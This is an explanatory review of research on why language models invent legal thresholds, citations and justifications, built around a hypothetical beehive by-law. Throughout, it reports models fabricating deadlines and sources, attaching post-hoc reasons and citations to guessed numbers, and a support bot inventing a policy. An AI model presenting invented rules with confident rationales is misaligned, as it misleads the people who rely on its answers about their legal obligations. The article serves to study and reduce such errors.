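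A model can also abstain and invent something in the same reply. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that do not exist, including legal terms. Its researchers read 64 of the abstentions by hand and found that 11 contained false information about a related concept. A test that only records whether the model declined would miss a number invented later in the reply.

### Results from late 2026

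Most of these figures come from models that newer ones have since replaced. The more current *NitiBench+* (November 2026) put questions about Thai law to 33 models and checked whether each section they cited exists. Gemini 4 Carbon invented 3 of the 3,995 sections it cited, or less than 0.1%, and all 13 proprietary models were at or near zero. Some small open models did far worse, such as Qwen3 8B at 19.2%.

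The best current models almost never cite a section of Thai law that does not exist, but that does not mean the section contains the rule they attribute to it.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 hallucinated more citations than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. That study, too, counted citations, and GPT-5.1 is no longer new. There still seems to be no count of invented thresholds in the newest models.

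### Why the rates cannot be averaged

Each of these percentages is a share of something different.

| Study | What the model had | What counted as an error | Share of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curran and colleagues | Only the question | A wrong summary or section number | All answers | 54% |
| Yadav and Gurugubelli, content | The whole contract | Any mismatch with the experts' version | Clauses correctly detected | 51–57% |
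| Yadav and Gurugubelli, absent clauses | The whole contract | Reporting a clause that is not there | Absent clauses | 8–19% |
| Roig (2026) | About 32,000 tokens of documents | Any specific answer | Questions about absent facts | 1–78%, median about 25% |
| Xiong and colleagues | One drug label | Answering instead of abstaining | Unanswerable questions | 0.3–23% |
| *NitiBench+*, Gemini 4 Carbon | Questions on Thai law | Citing a section that does not exist | Sections cited | Under 0.1% |

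The same beehive answer would score differently in each row. It would count as correct under *NitiBench+*, as a hallucination under Curran and colleagues' standard, and as a fabrication in an absence test. An average of the six rates would not describe any model or any situation a user might be in.

No single row gives the chance that a user will receive an invented threshold, since that depends on what people ask. If a fraction q of their questions ask for a number that the governing text does not set, and the model supplies one anyway in a fraction f of those cases, then q × f of all the questions produce an invented threshold. With f at 25%, the median in Roig's larger study, the result is 2.5% if q is 10% and 15% if q is 60%. Absence tests estimate f, but the testers choose q. In FDARxBench, for example, Xiong and colleagues made 23% of the questions unanswerable. None of these studies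 measures q for the questions that people actually ask, and it is probably high for questions about by-laws that rely on words like "reasonable".

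## Where do the number and the legal-sounding reason come from?

A model may answer "30 days" when a by-law sets no deadline for moving a beehive, then justify the figure, perhaps with a purpose ("to give owners time to find a new site") and a section number. The choice of 30 rather than 14 or 90 most likely comes from patterns in training text. The justification often comes after the number, and a model can produce one for almost any number.

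### Why a model says 30 days

Suppose a model has begun its answer with "The owner must move the hive within". In training text, some time periods follow words like these much more often than others. If the by-law is in the prompt, or the model memorised it during training, the by-law's figure can become the most likely continuation. Otherwise the model has only the general pattern to predict from.

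A weighted average captures the idea:

P(n) = Σ P(r) × P(n | r)

n is a number of days, r is a rule the question might be about, and the sum is over all such rules. This is an idealisation, since a model doesn't store a list of rules. If the question identifies the rule, one P(r) is close to 1 and the other rules add little to the sum. If nothing identifies it, the probability is spread over all the deadline rules that look similar, and the number that most of them share is the most probable.

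The table gives a toy example, with made-up probabilities and only four possible numbers.

| Deadline | Nothing identifies the rule | The same, at temperature 0.5 | By-law giving 60 days in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 30 days | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| 60 days | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| 90 days | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how strongly the program favours likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which raises the probability of 30 days from 0.50 to 0.74. If the program always takes the most likely token, the answer is 30 days every time.

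The user normally doesn't see these probabilities. "The owner has 30 days" reads the same whether the model gave 30 a probability of 0.50 or 0.96. Laws state deadlines without hedging, and a model that has learned to write like them will present its guesses the same way.

The hypothetical by-law sets no deadline, so all four numbers are wrong, and the words "must move the hive within" had already ruled out the correct answer. If the by-law did set a deadline, 30 days would be the best guess in the second column. The toy example therefore explains which number appears, but not why the model began a sentence that needed one.

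Models can make the same kind of guess about contracts, because notice periods and liability caps have customary values, so the "Skeptic" in Yadav and Gurugubelli's debate checked whether a date might be boilerplate.

Asking the question again can expose a guess. With the probabilities in the second column, ten attempts would give 30 days about five times and other numbers otherwise, and a user who saw the spread would have reason to doubt all of them. This fits Curran and colleagues' finding that answers a model repeated more often contained fewer hallucinations. But 30 days would come up about seven times in ten at temperature 0.5, and every time if the program always took the most likely token.

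### What experiments on numbers add

Three experiments come closest to this question, though none used legal deadlines. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, studied digits. Under Benford's law, which describes many collections of real-world figures, the first digit is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. Shao and colleagues found a similar skew in a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text. They then gave six open models seven kinds of arithmetic and algebra problem, chosen so that every digit was equally common in the correct answers.

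The models generated small digits too often. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%, and when an answer was wrong, the first wrong digit was even more likely to be small. In one example, a model had to double the last term of a sequence ending in 2.95, 1.81 and 8.26, but it treated 1.81 as the last term. The right number was in the prompt, so the error was not simply due to missing knowledge.

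To test whether the bias causes errors, Shao and colleagues switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1 in four of the models. This corrected about 0.2% to 5% of all answers, depending on the model and task, but it also made some correct answers wrong, so accuracy rose or fell by less than 1.5 percentage points. They take the corrections as evidence that the bias causes some errors, but they do not claim that digit frequencies in the training text cause the bias.

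Digit frequencies can't fully explain "30 days". If the first digit alone decided between the four deadlines in the toy example, Benford's law would predict 14 days 56% of the time and 30 days only 23%. A preference for 30 would have to come from the frequency of whole phrases such as "within 30 days", which Shao and colleagues did not count.

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random integer between 1 and a limit of up to 100, and computed the probability of each number directly from the models' outputs instead of collecting replies. The study covers 18 lines of open models, none larger than 8 billion parameters. For 15 of them, it compares the base model, trained only to predict text, with the version after *instruction tuning*, which is further training to follow requests.

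An ideal random picker would give each number from 1 to 30 a probability of 1/30, or 0.033. Instruction tuning moved the probabilities further from that ideal in all 15 pairs of base and tuned models, sometimes by a large margin. In Gemma 3 4B, the probability of 17 rose from 0.031 in the base version to 0.9996 in the tuned version. Tuning raised the probability of 17 in ten pairs but lowered it in five, so the models did not converge on one number.

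Taken literally, these results count against a preference for 30 days. Tuned models almost never returned the top of the range, so they hardly ever answered 30 when asked for a number from 1 to 30. With a limit of 100, they almost completely avoided multiples of 10, although the base models did not. The concentration of answers might still carry over to legal questions. If tuning also turns a mild preference among deadlines into near-certainty, a user could ask ten times and get the same invented 30 days each time, even at a temperature that would have spread the base model's answers. Ansari's study did not test this.

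In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked one small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick an integer from 1 to 30 and altered the activation of a single neuron just before it answered. The answer changed from 17 to 15. Before the edit, 17 had a probability of 0.60 among the thirty candidates and 15 had 0.40. Afterwards, 15 led by 0.51 to 0.49. Both answers would have looked equally firm to a user, with no sign that either was close to a tie.

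Huang and Liu selected this prompt because its top answer changed, which happened in only one of the 199 conditions they had measured across 18 prompts. Most of the other prompts were far from a tie. Their experiment traces how a change in preference spreads through later computation, but it does not show how training produced the preference for 17.

Picking a number from 1 to 30 is also a different task from recalling a statute. Any number in the range is a correct pick, but at most one deadline is correct under a statute, and the model may well have memorised it. The two tasks are most alike when the model has no rule to recall, but even then words such as "by-law" and "days" make some numbers more likely in a way that "random integer" does not. The experiments make it plausible that a model can strongly prefer one number without any fact to support it. To show that such preferences produce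 invented deadlines, someone would have to compare the deadlines that models invent with how often each one appears in their training text.

### Do compliance questions produce more fabrication?

Legal wording might make models more likely to invent things. Varga (2026), in *Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility*, reports that models fabricated 56.77% of the sources they gave for a regulatory-compliance question, compared with 37.59% for a factual question. The study's design makes it hard to attribute this large difference to the legal wording.

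Varga, the sole author, works at Neural Awareness Budapest, and the paper is mainly about how AI answers represent companies and brands. On 22 May 2026, Varga asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, without web search, seven questions in Hungarian about each of 100 Hungarian companies. Each question asked for a link or another reference. A program then checked the 2,062 sources in the replies and counted a source as fabricated if its link did not load normally or a registry of publications did not list it.

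| What the question asked for | Sources given | Counted as fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory proceedings, fines or obligations | 606 | 56.8% |
| Documents on the EU AI Act or AI ethics | 113 | 53.1% |
| GDPR data-handling policies | 279 | 53.1% |
| Sustainability reports | 274 | 46.4% |
| Company registration details (the factual comparison) | 290 | 37.6% |
| ISO certifications | 300 | 35.3% |
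| Results of data protection or security audits | 200 | 26.0% |

The study therefore measured dead links rather than invented rules. Some of the pages may exist, because in 155 of the 946 failures the website denied access or rejected the request as malformed. The program would also have counted a working link as real even if the page didn't support the claim. Varga set aside 90 sources for people to check but doesn't report the results.

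A bigger problem is that each row is based on a single question. Every company has registration details, but some have had no proceedings or fines in the past three years. The regulatory question therefore partly tests how a model answers when there is nothing to find, and the gap of 19 percentage points may come from missing records rather than from regulatory language. The audit question also concerns compliance, yet it produced the lowest rate. Claude supplied 1,881 of the 2,062 sources, so the sample mostly reflects one model. The significance tests also treat every source as independent, although replies to the regulatory question contained about three each.

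Varga's explanation goes well beyond these measurements, since it proposes five mechanisms and tests none of them. The most relevant one is that regulatory documents typically include an authority, a decision number and a link, so a compliance question would make all three likely in the answer, whether or not a decision exists. Varga also suggests that such a question implies that a record should exist, and that training rewards answers with specific sources.

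The failed links fit the idea of a template. The domain responded in 648 of the 946 failures, and 248 of the links led to missing pages on the websites of four kinds of Hungarian authority: the competition authority, the data protection authority, the central bank and the courts. A real authority with an invented page is much like a real section with an invented distance. A simpler explanation is that models remember the main addresses of well-known authorities but not those of individual decisions. Varga could have tested which explanation is right by asking for the same fact about the same company with and without the regulatory wording.

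### How a citation gets attached to a finished answer

A model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so it matters whether the number or the reason comes first. If the model writes "30 days" first, it might continue with "to give owners time to find a new site". If it writes "14 days", it might continue with "because a badly placed hive can endanger neighbours". Both reasons sound plausible, but the words of either reason can't have influenced the number, because the number was written first. Cursor's support bot similarly gave security as the reason for a device limit that did not exist.

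Citations can come about in the same way. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. A model might remember that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cite a document that happens to agree. That citation is correct but unfaithful, and they call the process *post-rationalisation*. The same process could lead the model to cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

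Some systems are designed to finish the answer first and then search separately for sources to support it. Faithful citations were more likely in the system Wallat and colleagues tested, Command R+, a Cohere model trained for RAG that receives the documents before it answers. Even so, Cohere's template has the model write the answer once without citations and then again with them.

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model would cite a document just because it contained a phrase from the model's answer. They took short cited phrases, such as "Emperor penguin", added each to another document, and asked the same question again. The model cited the altered document for the phrase in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but had not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

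The paper's abstract reports the higher figure as a finding that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. This overstates the result, because the rate applies to documents with planted text, not to ordinary answers. The test also infers the model's process from its output. The model might have read the planted phrase and relied on it carelessly, in which case the document did have a causal effect. The experiment does show, for this one model, that a matching phrase in a document on the right topic is often enough to attract a citation. For example, if an answer says hives must stand 3 metres from a boundary, a section requiring them to stand 3 metres from a footpath would be such a document.

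van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the process from the inside. They asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. By copying internal activations from one run into the other, they could see which parts of the model changed its tendency to cite. Much depended on whether the document and the question named the same thing, in this example Uganda. The model's internal representation of the answer itself was not among the most decisive factors.

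Van Dort and Heuss could also adjust the model's tendency to cite while leaving its answers almost unchanged. Strengthening the relevant components by a factor of 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening others removed 9 of 13 spurious ones. This suggests that citing and answering run partly in parallel, although they did not map how the model produces the answer and so could not measure the overlap. If larger models work similarly, a model asked about beehives could cite a section about beehives regardless of what distance it gives.

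Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, report a finding that doesn't fit a simple explanation of these results, in which the model's memory overrides the documents and the citation has no bearing on the answer. They had two Llama models write long reports from up to 15 documents and cite a source for each statement. A larger model judged the citations, and its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human assessors on a sample. About 31% of the 3-billion-parameter model's citations were wrong, compared with 19% of the 8-billion-parameter model's.

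Dassen and colleagues then measured activity inside each model as it generated the citation number. In such models, a mechanism called *attention* brings in information from earlier text, including the documents, while *feed-forward layers* supply much of what the model remembers. In both models, correct citations showed more feed-forward activity than wrong ones, the opposite of what would be expected if memory simply crowded out the documents. Dassen and colleagues interpret this as memory corroborating what the model reads. If so, citations to small towns' by-laws would be less reliable, because a model remembers little about them that could corroborate a citation, but the study did not involve law.

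The measurements are far from reliable for detecting wrong citations. A detector built from four of them did better than chance, but for the larger model only about a third of the citations it flagged were wrong. Readers can also easily miss a false reference if it is plausible. To show this, Dassen and colleagues planted a false citation of Shakespeare's *Sonnets* in their introduction and revealed it at the end.

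### Does written reasoning show what determined the answer?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Because this reasoning comes first, it could in principle determine the number, so a user might hope to find the real reason for "30 days" there.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) examines cases in which the model's answer is fixed before the reasoning begins. It describes an earlier test that inserts a mistake into the reasoning. A model that relies on the reasoning should then give a wrong answer, so if it still gives the right one, that answer must have come from somewhere else. The paper itself looks for the answer in the model's activations before the model writes any reasoning. It then tests whether pushing the activations towards another answer changes the model's reply more than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction.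 A larger change would mean that the early signal helps cause the answer as well as predict it.

Sometimes a model's answer visibly contradicts its reasoning. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) gives an example in which the reasoning points to option B but the model answers D. Another example is closer to the legal case because the reasoning does lead to the answer. The model praises option B for "elegantly connecting the hidden variables", although nothing in the question connects meat prices with grain, vegetables or cooking oil. A reader who skims the answer will see a reason, but has to go back to the question to notice that it is unsupported.

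Developers sometimes give a model a question together with its answer and ask for reasoning that leads from one to the other. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) finds that seeing the answer encourages the model to rationalise it. Trying to suppress the answer's influence made the reasoning depend on it even more. The paper instead proposes having the model plan an abstract outline first.

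Much the same thing happens when a user reads "30 days" and asks "why 30?" The number is already in the conversation, and the model has to write an explanation that leads to it. That explanation is therefore poor evidence of where the number came from. Asking for the exact words of the section is more useful, because the user can compare the reply with the by-law.

### Can a reason added afterwards still be a good one?

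Lawyers often reach a conclusion before they look for authority to support it. A statute found this way is still valid, so criticising a model for working in the same order may seem unfair.

The objection is right about what makes an answer legally sound, since neither textual basis nor legal warrant depends on how the model arrived at the number. If a model guesses 3 metres and then cites a section that does require 3 metres, a resident who reads the section has everything they need. The citation is correct, although Wallat and colleagues would call it right for the wrong reason.

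That defence works for a reason that someone has checked. An unchecked reason is worth much less, because a model can supply one for a wrong number almost as easily as for a right one. Suppose that half of a model's deadlines are right, and that a plausible reason accompanies 95% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. For a reader who sees a plausible reason, the probability that the deadline is right is

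0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

which is hardly better than the 0.50 they started with. Now suppose the reader opens the cited section and finds the deadline there, which happens with 90% of the right deadlines and 2% of the wrong ones (perhaps because the text is out of date). The probability rises to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.02), or about 0.98. These figures are made up, but the contrast does not depend on their exact values. A reason is informative only to the extent that wrong answers tend to lack it.

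A purpose is also weaker than a citation because it doesn't show that the rule exists. "To protect neighbours from stings" may be an excellent reason for a council to require 3 metres, but confirming that bees sting won't show whether the council did so.

How the model arrived at a correct answer also matters to whoever runs the system. Suppose the by-law does require 3 metres, and the model answers correctly from memory and cites the section. The council then changes the distance to 5 metres, and the operator replaces the document. A model that relied on the document would now answer 5, but one that relied on memory might still answer 3 and cite the new text for it. An operator who only confirmed that the original answer was correct could not have told the two models apart. Wallat and colleagues propose a similar check: if someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, a faithful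 system should either change its statement or turn to other evidence.

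## Why does the model answer instead of saying it found no rule?

A model that begins its answer with "The owner must move the hive within" could have begun with "The by-law sets no deadline". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the best-known explanation of why models so often guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they argue that the first stage of training makes some false statements unavoidable, and that developers then judge models by tests on which guessing scores better than abstaining. The revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment with four commercial models.

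### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A birthday is a good test because a model can't infer it from other people's birthdays, whereas it can learn spelling from patterns that recur in millions of texts.

The argument starts from a simpler task, sorting statements into true and false ones. Any language model can be used to do this crudely, by counting a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that rarely generated false birthdays would give them very little probability, and would therefore sort birthdays well. So a model that sorts them badly must also generate false ones. Roughly, it generates false statements at least twice as often as it makes sorting mistakes on an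 equal mix of true and false statements.

Kalai and colleagues then define *arbitrary facts*. Each question has a set of possible answers, and chance picks the correct one, with equal probability for every answer and independently of all other questions. "I don't know" is also a valid response. A question is a *singleton* if the training data answers it exactly once. The *singleton rate* is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. Whatever the training method, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

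error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to its more likely responses and how often those responses occur in real text. The usual training objective keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some probabilities up or down.

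The singleton rate estimates how much the training data leaves out. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the facts in a large sample turn up only once, about 20% of further draws will be facts that the sample lacks, which a model can't have learned from it. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses a hypothetical in which someone picks the correct answers to the missing questions only after training has ended, which changes nothing for the model.

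The correction terms are large unless N is large. For birthdays, each with 364 wrong dates, the 2/m term subtracts only about half a percentage point, so if the singleton rate is 20% and δ is zero, the result depends mostly on N.

| Training examples (N) | Subtracted for sample size | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | None, because the result is negative |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
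| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |

Kalai and colleagues also describe a training method whose error rate in the last case would be at most about 20.1%, so the lower bound there could not be much higher.

### How well by-laws fit the theorem

The Nature version mentions facts in town meeting notes as likely singletons. A small town's by-law is probably similar, if the training data includes it at all. The theorem would then suggest many errors about local rules and few about a famous national one.

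However, by-laws only loosely fit the definition of arbitrary facts. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, but there may be only ten plausible wrong deadlines. In that case 2/m is 0.2, which cancels a singleton rate of 20%, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Some deadlines are also more likely than others. If 30 days is common in by-laws, a model that always guesses 30 will be right more often than the theorem assumes.

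The theorem also assumes that every question has a specific correct answer. It therefore applies better to a by-law that sets a number the model never learned than to the hypothetical section 4, which requires only "a reasonable distance".

Kalai and colleagues raise a further difficulty with references to publications. Many websites and reading lists mention the same book or article, so few references should appear only once in the training data, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. The same could be true of section numbers in well-known statutes. They also list other causes of error, such as false statements in the training data and questions unlike anything in it.

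The theorem applies to base models. Later training can make a model less calibrated, and then the bound no longer forces it to make errors. A program that answered from a fixed list and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, since models can abstain.

This result can be reconciled with a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises the proof as counting any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination, which presumably includes an honest "I don't know".

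### Why guessing scores better

Kalai and colleagues explain why later training doesn't teach models to abstain by comparing them to students in an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one. A student who is 40% sure of an answer expects 0.4 points from writing it down and none from leaving a blank, and even a student who is only 1% sure does better on average by answering.

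They propose telling the model that it should answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t, and charging it t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point and an abstention zero. If the model's probability of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p exceeds t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The text of the 2025 paper gives the cost as 2, but the formula and the Nature version give 3.) A model with 40% confidence would then expect 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points, so it should abstain.

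| Target t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 40% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much harm the answer could do. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up an acronym's meaning does less harm than making up an elevator's capacity limit.

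Most public tests use the scoring in the first row. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but its grading instructions suggest that an answer with factual errors could still score higher than "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds no reward for abstaining in any of four benchmarks, and argues that such scoring selects for models that produce a number whether or not it is right.

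The ranking of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, depends on whether wrong answers are penalised. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 76.8% of the questions, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which abstained on most questions. If each correct answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8.

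### Do these incentives explain real models?

The survey of benchmarks shows how people score models, not how companies train them. Kalai and colleagues argue that scores influence developers' choices of data and training methods. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training models under different scoring rules.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) comes closer to a direct test because it varies the rewards a model receives during training. Without a penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, the model became much more cautious. This version handled unanswerable questions best, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell sharply. Adding the penalty restored much of that accuracy. Training rewards can therefore make a model more or less willing to abstain.

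Incentives can't be the whole explanation, since developers with access to the same public benchmarks have produced models that behave very differently. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 made-up microbe names, using a prompt that explicitly allowed "NA" for unknown species. GPT-5-nano made up an answer for 0.5% of the names and Llama 3.2 3B for 92%. Human feedback may also push models to answer, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and a resident who asks for a distance may well prefer an answer that contains one.

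To test a remedy, Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the prompt included a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the same method raised Grok 4's average score from 0.22 to 0.26 and also raised the other three models' scores.

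The four models also abstained more as the stated target rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and without the double-checking, all four scored below zero, so a model that always abstained would have beaten them.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that smaller models barely respond to the target, t. The study tested four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of later training. At t = 0.75, the models abstained on an average of 20% of the questions. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, however, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

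The models were responding to the mention of abstaining rather than to the stakes. Moon also trained one of them on examples with different targets, but it still didn't consistently follow targets that weren't in those examples. Announcing a penalty is therefore much less effective in small models than the exam analogy suggests, and a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model has weighed its confidence against the penalty for an error.

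### Changes in grading

Some developers and testers now penalise wrong answers. Anthropic reports a net score, which is correct answers minus incorrect ones. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than Mythos 5 on this measure. It abstained less often and gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, so it would have ranked higher on accuracy alone.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), of the testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. It is scored from −100 to 100 and penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

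The new measures still count for little in overall rankings. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience made up 10% of the company's headline index in early November 2026, and avoiding hallucinations made up 5%. Hallucination tests used to get even less attention, though. Stanford's AI Index reported in 2025 that they had "struggled to gain traction", but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* covers AA-Omniscience in its chapter on responsible AI.

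### Where the decision to answer forms

Incentives might explain why training favours answers, but not what happens inside a model when it is given a question it can't answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, looking just before each model generated its first token.

A model first computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token and then converts these scores into probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues collected the tokens that begin phrases such as "Don't know" and "Insufficient evidence", and treated all other tokens as the beginning of an answer. The *commit-abstain margin* for a question x is

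Δ(x) = highest logit among answer tokens − highest logit among abstention tokens

A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 on one question with no answer. Since probabilities grow exponentially with logits, its top answer token was about 26 times as likely as its top abstention token.

They took 1,000 questions from each of three collections. One has questions with no definitive answer, and another has multi-step questions with a necessary document missing. The third, SQuAD 2.0, is closest to the beehive case because its unanswerable questions come with a passage that looks relevant but doesn't contain the answer.

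The sign of the margin matched what the models went on to do in 97.6% of cases. A randomly chosen answerable question had a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 81% of the time, so the models' internal states contain some information about whether a question has an answer. But the margin was not negative for 27% of the unanswerable questions, which means it still favoured answering them. This share ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

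To find out which parts of the model produce the margin, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every feed-forward layer and every *attention head*, a single unit of the attention mechanism. A gate can be fully open, closed or anywhere in between. The procedure has three steps:

1. Adjust the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, without changing the model itself.
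2. Push all the gates open. Parts whose gates stay closed are "abstention-promoting".
3. Return to the result of the first step and push all the gates closed. Parts whose gates stay open are "commitment-promoting".

The circuit typically contained about 5% of a model's parts. The remaining parts followed the push and had little effect on the margin.

The parts of the model that promote answering tended to come earlier than those that promote abstaining. A model computes in layers, and over the first 80% of them the margin in favour of answering grew, whether or not the model eventually abstained. After that, the margin fell sharply when the model abstained, but when the model wrongly answered, it kept rising until about 90% of the way through and then fell too little to change the outcome. Making the abstention-promoting parts up to three times stronger reduced wrong decisions to answer from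 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%.

Removing the commitment-promoting parts changed far more decisions from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than from answering to abstaining (3.4%), the opposite of what their label suggests. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these parts help separate answerable from unanswerable questions, so removing them destroys the distinction. The gating method selects parts that behave differently on the two kinds of question, and such parts do not necessarily drive the model to answer.

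A small separate network, trained to decide from the circuit's activity whether the model should answer, made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own margin. Needless abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. On two collections of questions not used in training, the network gained 6.9 points on average.

This method requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial systems don't have. It also addresses only questions without an answer, so it would not stop a model from misstating a deadline that does exist. With by-laws, the correct reply may be "The by-law sets no fixed distance", which begins with "The", as many ordinary answers do. A measure based on the first token might well classify that reply as a failure to abstain.

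### Familiar names

Nguyen and colleagues refer to earlier work on circuits that recognise names and cause hallucinations when they misfire. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore declines when it doesn't know a name. If the name is familiar but the model hasn't learned the fact in question, the name alone can switch off the refusal.

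The name of a well-known statute may also suppress a refusal, even if the model has never learned the deadline that the user wants. This is a guess, because the experiments concerned people's names.

### Hallucinations that training reinforces

When developers train models that write out their reasoning, many reward only the final answer. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) suspected in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* that this also rewards false statements made along the way. In their example, a model reasons that Mount Everest is in Arizona, corrects itself and ends with the right answer. Training then makes the whole text more likely, including the false statement about Everest.

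Researchers trained six open models on two sets of knowledge questions and used GPT-4.1-mini to pick out false statements from reasoning that had led to correct answers. They turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question and tested whether the model chose it more often after the training step that rewarded it than just before. On average, the models chose these statements 4.83 percentage points more often after that step. The increase was 0.17 points for false statements the models made about questions outside the training set, which earned no reward.

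Retracting a false statement changed how well the models memorised it by only 0.08 points. When "None of the above" was the right choice, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after a false statement had been rewarded.

A model could learn an invented threshold this way. For example, it might write that by-laws usually require 3 metres while working on a question about hives, drop the idea and still earn a reward for a correct final answer. Atmakuru and Goyal did not use legal questions, though, and they caution that choosing a false statement from a list is not the same as volunteering it in an answer. The increase of about five points is also modest, so it would add to existing errors rather than account for most of them.

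### Questions that presuppose a rule

The question "How many metres must it be?" assumes that some rule sets a number of metres. Linguists call this assumption a *presupposition*. The question "Does the by-law set a minimum distance?" doesn't have this presupposition. If the by-law requires only "a reasonable distance", the first question's presupposition is false, and the model has to reject it to answer correctly.

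Some models rarely decline to answer. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a model that runs on users' own devices made up answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises. It needlessly declined only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions. The other small models in the comparison made up answers to false-premise questions at rates at least 42 percentage points lower.

The wording of a question also affects the answer. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites a study of health questions in which models agreed with false claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly. "How many metres must it be?" contains a fairly strong presupposition, since "must" implies a binding rule and "how many" implies a number.

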